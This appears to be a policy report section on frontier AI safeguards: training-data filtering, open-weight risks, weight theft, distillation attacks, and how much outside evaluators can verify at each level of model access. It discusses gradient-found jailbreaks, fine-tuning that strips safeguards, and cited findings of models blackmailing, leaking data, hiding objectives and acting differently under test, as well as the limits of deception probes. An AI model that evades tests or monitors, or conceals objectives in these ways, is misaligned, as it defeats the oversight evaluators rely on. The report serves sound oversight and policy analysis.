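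On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon defeated circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

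Filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that somebody gives it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a user who can find the right text may not gain much from the model anyway. Training models on false biology didn't help and often raised the scores it was meant to lower.

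The experiment is good evidence that filtering makes tampering harder, but it doesn't establish how well a large model would resist a well-funded attacker. The tampering used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took about 17 hours on two processors. A government or a large company could afford far more. The questions also tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what a dangerous project needs. Filtering would probably be harder for hacking, because much of the dangerous knowledge is also ordinary programming knowledge.

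Other durable safeguards look less promising so far. *Beyond the Binary* recommends research into TAR, a method that trains a model to resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because in earlier tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's other abilities. The closest earlier experiment with filtered data used models with at most 500 million weights and only 500 steps of tampering.

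A regulator that wanted developers to filter their training data would have to require it before training. It would also need to know exactly what they removed and how they checked the result. Several large developers had mentioned filtering by 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published these details.

Providers of hosted models could also use the technique, by training a model without the dangerous knowledge and connecting it to a specialist database only when a vetted user asks. A jailbreak on an ordinary account would then expose much less of that knowledge.

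### Approving each download

Some models may be too dangerous to publish but valuable to science. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers let only credentialed researchers download the weights of these models. Biomedical archives such as dbGaP and UK Biobank already share sensitive data this way, and they require users to meet security standards. Researchers who don't qualify could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving the weights.

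In February 2023, Meta limited downloads of its first LLaMA model to approved applicants, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the files publicly. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved institution has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 institutions and about 63% with 1,000. Approved downloads can work for a small group or a short period, but a developer that wants thousands of outside researchers to hold the weights should expect a leak.

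Developers could mark each copy of the weights to trace a leak to its source. This might make recipients more careful, though a determined recipient can circumvent current marks.

### The case for publishing

People who have the weights don't need the developer's permission to study the model, which matters most when they want to criticize it. AISI uses open weights for some of its research. An organization can also run the model on its own computers, so its data never reaches an AI company, and no provider can change or retire the version the organization relies on.

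Open models also make people less dependent on the companies that host closed ones. A start-up that can't get permission to build a security product on Claude can build one on an open model. A foreign hospital running an open model on its own computers could have kept using it when the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026. *Beyond the Binary* cites a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost double the year before, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. It also notes that there is little direct research on what open-weight models contribute to the economy.

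Defenders as well as attackers can use open models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the main download site for open models. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, which have far fewer specialists than Hugging Face.

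These benefits rarely depend on a model being able to write exploits. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, and most are too weak to cause concern. The dispute is about the few strongest models, because publishing those gives the most to researchers and small companies but also to attackers.

### How far open models lag behind

The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

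AISI found that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the simulation because it has fewer tests of that kind. Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

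The newest estimate is longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. This doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

All these figures could be off in either direction. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This is plausible because developers can train for a public test. But the essay also warns that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals, which would make the gap look too large. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates what open models can do.

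Closed models have been improving quickly, so models a few months apart can also differ greatly in strength. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed US models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Google Chrome flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, so by this measure the partners had the ability to themselves for about four months. Because Anthropic competes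 with Z.ai, its tests need outside support. The US government's testers did rate GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

A rule that binds only closed developers therefore gives defenders more time. If a law keeps a closed model's hacking abilities from the public, attackers may get similar abilities from an open model four to seven months later. That is long enough for the vendor that needs 55 days to repair a flaw. The vendor with 200 flaws, which finishes around day 104, would have about two weeks to spare if the lag were four months. Once open models catch up, the restriction still inconveniences the closed model's honest users but does much less to stop attackers. Legislators could give such a rule a review date and require new tests of open models before renewing it.

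Defenders may also have to change how they work. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes were already public, so restrictions on closed models would not have prevented this. Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

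### What governments have decided about open weights

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify limits on publishing weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish open models.

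Open models may also fall outside the government's voluntary testing before release. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the unpublished framework did not yet cover them, although officials had discussed them with companies that month. If the report is right, the testing leaves out the models that, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. In that case, the developer must assess and reduce the risks as the developer of a closed model would. The EU's voluntary code of practice focuses on safeguards and documentation before release because developers can't easily monitor an open model afterwards.

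China's rules on generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* found in July 2025 that they dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous abilities. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were then publishing most of their models, though observers wondered whether the government would eventually stop them to protect national interests. If Beijing restricted publication, it would probably lengthen the lag more than any American rule would, since the leading open models in these tests are Chinese.

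### Stealing the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, defines five security levels for model weights by the strongest attacker that the defences at each level should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
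| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer can make theft harder by reducing the number of people and programs that can read the weights, requiring two people to approve each access, and limiting how fast data can leave the data centre. The last measure works because the files are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If unapproved traffic can leave at no more than one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy the model, which gives the security team time to notice.

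The companies' public accounts suggest that they have aimed below the top two levels for most models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data. Its policy at the time aimed to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company or the most sophisticated insiders, which is close to SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year refers directly to RAND's levels, recommending about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. Both documents describe the companies' own standards and targets, so a regulator that relied on them would have to send its own experts to test the defences by attacking them.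 RAND concluded that stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

Every rule about who may use a hosted model depends on the provider holding the only copies. In the order of June 2026, Lutnick cited the danger from foreign military intelligence, and such agencies are the attackers in the last two rows of the table. A company with SL3 defences can refuse them an account and still lose the weights to them. Such theft can also undermine an export licence requirement, a trusted access programme or a defenders' head start.

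Theft usually spreads a model less widely than publication does. A government that steals a model has a reason to keep it secret and needs many advanced chips to run it at scale, so export controls on chips still have some effect. But the developer may never learn of the theft, and then it can't warn defenders that their head start is over.

A law can require a security level, but the requirement has to apply before training finishes, because the weights are worth stealing from then on. Staff, cloud companies and government testers also need enough access to do their work, and each additional site that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from.

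### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of prompts. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it with somebody else's model through an ordinary account, without obtaining the weights. The new model learns only from what the original will answer. It doesn't automatically acquire the original's safeguards, so the rival can publish a model with some of the same abilities and weaker protection.

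In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. By Anthropic's count, they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy paying customer could produce, so a simple limit on each account would not have stopped the copying.

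Anthropic made further accusations in September, reported in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which draws on Bloomberg. Anthropic said Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own and trained on the exchanges. Anthropic counted 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most apparently in Singapore or Japan, and nearly 300,000 forwarded requests in one ten-day period. Moonshot's exchanges from May to July totalled more than 23 million. Anthropic also alleged that SenseTime had bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, which would let a developer copy a model without opening an account.

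The forwarding also exposed people who didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic received requests from a user it linked to the Chinese military, material from a Chinese police system and working passwords for a Russian government database. The identity checks and logs that help a provider catch copying also let an American company see foreign users' private data.

These are Anthropic's own figures and attributions, and the company competes with the firms it accuses. Adevărul reports in *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment, and that OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a rival's model gained from them. Distillation may partly explain why open models lag closed ones by so little, but nobody has published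 a reliable estimate of how much it contributes.

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on early evidence, that new defences had cut the data copiers harvested by about 90% to 99%. The main target is the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, which is especially useful for training. Anthropic told reporters that the defences wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If the claimed reduction is right, a copier would need 10 to 100 times as long to collect the same amount of reasoning by the same means.

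Anthropic also admitted that its new defences have limits. CNN Chile reports that the company expects copiers to keep looking for ways around them, and that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to do so. Copiers spread their requests over Anthropic's own API, cloud platforms and other AI companies, so one provider sees only part of the traffic. Some honest developers had to update their software. Anthropic said it had turned away significant revenue from copiers, and a company that needed the money more might be less strict.

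Safeguards against dangerous requests may also limit what a rival can copy. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, tried to distil cyber abilities from Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the allegation is true, the strict filters on Anthropic's newest model did not prevent the copying, because Z.ai could use other models with weaker filters.

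A law against copying would therefore have to cover all providers of comparable models, including the cloud companies that resell them. It could require them to verify high-volume customers and share warnings about fraudulent networks, with limits on the personal data they exchange. It should allow distillation that the original developer permits, and testing by researchers who need to send a model thousands of prompts. The penalties would mostly fall on companies that local courts can reach.

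## What outside evaluators can establish at each level of access

A researcher who sends a hosted model thousands of prompts can look just like someone trying to copy it, but may be checking a claim the provider has made. Suppose a developer says that its model never gives working exploit code to an unvetted user. The researcher can disprove this with one answer that contains such code, but supporting it is much harder, and how strong the evidence can be depends on what else the developer is willing to show.

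### From outputs to internals

Software engineers distinguish black-box tests, in which the tester sees only a program's inputs and outputs, from white-box tests, in which the tester can also look inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies this distinction to audits of AI models, with grey-box access in between. It adds outside-the-box access, which means access to documents and other information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

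| Access | What the evaluator receives | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Answers to prompts | Standard question sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error |
| Documents (outside-the-box) | Training data, code, methods, the developer's own test results | Reviews of the developer's data and methods, and tests aimed at likely weak points |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token | Attacks guided by those probabilities, and better estimates of rare behaviour |
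| Full internals (white-box) | Weights, activations (the numbers a model computes as it handles an input) and gradients (how a small change would alter the result) | Attacks that follow the gradients, fine-tuning, and study of how the model reaches an answer |

Access to documents is separate from access to the model, not a step between seeing its outputs and seeing its internals. An evaluator might have every training record but be unable to query the model, or have full access to the weights without knowing what data produced them.

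Researchers also disagree about where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box method. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues classify fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). A law that promised evaluators "grey-box access" could therefore include or exclude fine-tuning, one of their most useful tests, depending on which definition a court adopted. Legislators would do better to list the operations that evaluators may perform.

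*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists the operations researchers need to perform on models, based on a review of published safety research and interviews with AI researchers. Most evaluations required only the ability to query a model automatically, preferably after some fine-tuning. Research into how models work required much more access, often including the ability to change a model's internal activity while it runs. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get access to a suitable model. Others had results they couldn't explain because the developer had not disclosed how it trained the model.

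Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers offer a research API. It would tell researchers exactly which model they were using, show the probabilities behind each answer, allow fine-tuning, and keep old versions available so that others could repeat an experiment. It would also offer families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. Commercial interfaces have changed since 2023, so parts of this list may be out of date. However, *Model access for third-parties*, an essay on an online forum, warns that the gap between what a laboratory's staff and outsiders can use may keep growing.

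### What tests of outputs can prove

Behavioural evaluations can prove that a model is able to do something. If a model writes a working exploit, the evaluator knows it has that ability without examining its internals. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability or have refused, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt.

A developer can remove some of this doubt while still showing only outputs. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators a version of the model without refusal training, a switch to turn off the filters, and the reasoning the model writes before it answers. An evaluator checking the claim about exploit code could then test the model with the safeguards off, to see what it can do, and again with them on, to see how much of that an ordinary user can reach.

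#### The rule of three

If a model safely handles *n* independent requests of the kind that users send, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that the model handles all *n* requests safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

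After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 1,000. A model that receives 10 million requests a day could therefore still fail about 10,000 times a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but these tests can't establish that. Evaluators would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to ten failures a day.

Evaluators can learn more by concentrating their tests on one type of request. If only 1% of requests ask for exploits, and all 3,000 tests do too, the limit of about one failure per 1,000 applies to 100,000 requests a day and allows about 100 failures a day. A regulator who reads "no failures in 3,000 tests" should therefore ask which requests the evaluators tested and how often users make them.

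#### When the limit doesn't hold

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of 100 ideas, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of an idea, the evaluators have in effect run only 100 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3%, or 300,000 failures in 10 million requests.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. An attacker tries one phrasing after another until something works, then reuses that phrasing and shares it with others. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is a very poor guide to how long it would take an attacker to find a phrasing that works.

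The limit does not hold if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for covert misbehaviour, raised this concern about the low deception rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail and leaking data, and distinguished tests from real deployment. They point out that a model that conceals an objective throughout its tests produces the same results as a model that never had one. Increasing the number of clean answers from 3,000 to three million would not help an evaluator tell the two apart.

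Evaluators still need to test outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI audits, recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the system itself at less risk than deeper access. For example, evaluators can use prompts to check whether a filter described in a system's documentation works. They would miss the filter if they studied only the model's weights.

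### Documents and time

Documents help evaluators decide what to test. If the developer's records show that it trained a filter almost entirely on English requests, for example, an evaluator with a week for testing would try other languages first. Evaluators can also find problems in the training data itself. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

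Developers can share their own test results in more or less detail. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR, an organization that measures how well models carry out long tasks, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is useful if true, but METR couldn't check it. Sample sizes and a description of the methods let an evaluator judge how far to trust a result. Full reports and transcripts also let an evaluator find out whether a model scored low on a dangerous task only because the developer had left the model's safeguards on.

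A weakness of documents is that the developer writes them and chooses which to hand over. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The second level requires more confidential information and covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet, so a determined company could probably fool an auditor today.

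Evaluators can do less when they have less time, whatever their level of access. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is about as long as the 30-day window in the American order on testing before release. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat a run that went wrong.

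### What looking inside adds

Even partial access to a model's internals can greatly reduce the number of requests an evaluator needs to send. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with an agreement 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the replies needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the agreement at least once. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can get the 0.1% figure from a single request. This measures only how the reply begins, and the model might still go on to refuse, but the evaluator can use it to choose which requests to test further.

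With gradients, evaluators can search for attacks systematically, because they can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a harmful answer. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. Attackers can sometimes develop such prompts without access to the target model. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that researchers built on an open model and that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An evaluator restricted to hand-written prompts may thus have weaker tools than an attacker with an open model and a good processor.

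Fine-tuning is the most direct way to find abilities that refusal training has hidden but not removed. If a model writes exploits after a few hours of further training, the knowledge was probably already in the model.

Evaluators can also study what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If an auditor read thousands of conversations and found no case of a model flattering users according to their politics, that would be some evidence that it doesn't. The evidence would be stronger if a classifier that reads the model's activations couldn't tell whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, because the model would then seem to have no information to base the flattery on. A better classifier might still find that information.

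#### How well these methods work

The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether a concept is present. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

Those figures are impressive for a test of a few hundred responses but less so for a busy service. Suppose a model gives 10 million responses a day and 1,000 of them are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 950, but it would also flag about 100,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. An auditor can use such a probe to choose which responses to examine. But the false alarms would make it a poor basis for declaring a model deceptive, and an auditor couldn't use it to declare a model honest because it misses 1% to 5% of deceptive responses.

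Seth and Sankarapu also describe a blind exercise in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The teams with tools for studying the model's internals did much better than a team that had no access to the data. This is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't establish how much of the advantage came from studying the internals, because the less successful team lacked the data as well.

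Results for sparse autoencoders, a popular method meant to break a model's activations down into separate, readable concepts, are discouraging. In several studies cited by Seth and Sankarapu, the method performed worse than simple probes, and in one it failed to beat random baselines. Models can also represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A probe meant to detect deception may then detect something that merely tends to accompany it.

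### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu use these limits to criticize current law. They argue that governments increasingly ask for evidence of properties that outsiders cannot check, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They call this mismatch the audit gap. For each law or guideline, they define it as the difference between the level of access that its accepted evidence implicitly requires and the highest level that independent evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

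Seth and Sankarapu applied this to 21 instruments and discussed seven cases in detail. Seventeen of the instruments are laws, guidelines and other national or international instruments that followed the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. The other four, included for comparison, are the recommendation itself, a UN resolution, the companies' voluntary safety frameworks and a vetoed Californian bill.

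| Instrument | Evidence it accepts | Can independent evaluators check the claims? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Behavioural tests and documents | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | Behavioural tests and documents | No |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behavioural tests | Yes for some claims, partly for others |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behavioural tests and documents | Partly |
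| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Behavioural tests and documents | Partly |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Behavioural tests | Partly |
| OECD recommendation (2019) | Behavioural tests | Partly |

Singapore does best because its requirements are more modest. Companies that use its AI Verify toolkit run fixed tests for properties such as bias and robustness, which anyone else can repeat. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient for claims of this kind and for showing that a model has a particular ability, but not for claims that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive. An evaluator would need evidence from inside the model to support those claims.

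#### How far to trust the ratings

The distinction between kinds of claim is convincing, and the rule of three supports it. The ratings are less secure, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also acknowledge that deciding what access evaluators should be able to get is partly a value judgement. Changing the five most debatable ratings did not alter their main finding that no instrument had all its claims within evaluators' reach.

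More seriously, the ratings don't always follow the definition. SB 53 accepts behavioural tests and documents as evidence, and outside evaluators can already get some of this, so the gap should be modest by the definition. Seth and Sankarapu still give the law their worst rating because this evidence can't prove what they think the law presumes, and they place the law's requirement at the grey-box level in a diagram.

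Evaluators may lack access to the evidence that a law accepts, and that evidence may be too weak for the claim it is meant to support. More access solves only the first problem. Even if California gave evaluators the full weights, a developer could still comply with SB 53 by submitting its own test results. The law may also presume less than Seth and Sankarapu think. It requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, and a company can do that honestly without proving that its model has no hidden objectives.

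Seth and Sankarapu admit that methods for studying a model's internals are not mature enough to close the gap by themselves. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and support it in three ways. A probe would show that the model recognizes such requests. An experiment that alters selected activations would identify the components responsible for the refusal. A comparison with the model before its safety training would show that the training had produced those components. An independent evaluator would then try to reproduce all three results within a fixed computing budget and publish the outcome, whatever it was.

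They estimate that evaluators could now do the probe work on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, inside sealed hardware that protects the weights. The full set of tests is not yet feasible on models with more than 400 billion weights. They concede that a developer could train a model to pass. If the trial failed, they would want governments to ask for narrower claims, which seems more honest than asking companies to certify something nobody can check.

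### What current rules ask for and what they secure

On paper, the EU's code of practice goes furthest, because it requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the code doesn't specify what any of these involves.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill the gap. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. The middle level adds partial internals and substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. The highest adds full internals and comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. They believe these levels match the code's three standards. Seth and Sankarapu read the same code as accepting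 behavioural evidence alone. Because specialists can read one word as anything from an API key to the complete weights, a developer in a hurry will probably provide only an API key. The 20 business days are the only part of the requirement that an inspector could easily measure.

California considered a stricter approach in SB 1047, which would have required third-party safety determinations and the ability to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which became law in 2025, instead requires developers to publish reports on how they assess catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days. It doesn't require an independent audit before release, so it gives outside evaluators no access they didn't already have. Losing SB 1047's audits may matter less than it seems. Seth and Sankarapu believe the audits would have needed methods that nobody yet uses at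 scale, so auditors might have certified more than they could know. An audit limited to narrower claims would have avoided that problem.

#### Embedded evaluators

Developers have since offered more access than these laws require. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

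Evaluators who work inside a company for months could learn things that a week of tests before release can't show, such as how the company uses unreleased models, whether its staff act on warnings, and which results the published report omits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover these matters at the second level they propose.

The pledges have not yet been fulfilled, however, and much depends on their terms. An evaluator who can enter a company's offices but not query its latest model has less access than one with a good research API. Evaluators also need to be able to publish unfavorable findings without losing their place. Those who work alongside a company's engineers every day for a long time may become reluctant to embarrass them.

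#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists as internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The controls must cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems by themselves. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents of that last kind.

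The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as a light regulatory approach that relies on companies to police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

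The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the clause on auditors, who are to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is a narrower question than whether a model is safe, and an auditor with enough access could answer much of it. The auditor could secretly plant 300 forbidden actions in a company's systems and count the alarms. If the monitors caught all 300, the rule of three would put their miss rate for actions like those below about 1%. But "as intended" lets the company decide what its controls are for, so a monitor that watches only for biological threats could pass if the company intended nothing more.

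CNA reported that the companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, announce a process for putting the controls in place by that date, and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance.

A company can meet the December deadline before any audit has taken place. The auditor may start work up to a month before the minimum standards exist. Starting early could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards stricter, but an auditor who helps write them will find it harder to criticize them later. The companies choose the auditor and presumably pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose such financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient firm, and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. The accord's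 published milestones include none of these safeguards and don't specify what the auditor may see.

### Giving more access without giving away the weights

Developers reasonably fear that deeper access will leak their models or secrets, but evaluators can often do the same work without receiving a copy of the weights.

A company can let outside evaluators test a model remotely without letting them copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access when the evaluator can run any procedure on the model's internals through an interface. In another version, the evaluator develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real model. Researchers already work remotely on the internals of large open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a shared service for people who can't afford the hardware. The service doesn't cover closed models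 such as Claude, but its designers say companies could technically support it.

Remote access still leaks some information. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who inferred internal details of a model, such as its size, from the probabilities it returned. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a small part of the weights may be harmless, but that some combinations of weights and activations might let a skilled person reconstruct the model. A developer therefore needs to be able to refuse particular requests. If an evaluator objects, a third party should settle the dispute, because otherwise the developer could refuse any test it expected its model to fail.

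Evaluators who need unrestricted access can work in a secure room at the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear site inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Working on site protects the model's weights well but costs more and takes longer to organize. It can also expose the evaluator's secrets to the developer, which would be a problem for anyone bringing a test like the US government's classified benchmark.

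Contracts can govern evaluators' conduct where technical controls can't. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and in the United States a public board sets their standards. AI evaluators could work in the same way, but a developer could use a confidentiality clause meant to protect trade secrets to suppress an embarrassing result. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith research, and an access programme set up by policymakers and run by an independent intermediary. Such an intermediary could admit critics whom the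 developer would have turned away.

#### What developers object to

Theft is the most serious objection to giving outside evaluators access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and identified seven security risks, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, stolen passwords, and access that continues after an evaluation has ended. They match each risk to the kinds of access that create it and suggest who should guard against it. The British defence institute RUSI published the report with Google's support. The approach is practical because it lets a developer respond to a specific risk without cutting off all access. For example, an evaluator who needs only activations shouldn't also receive the training data.

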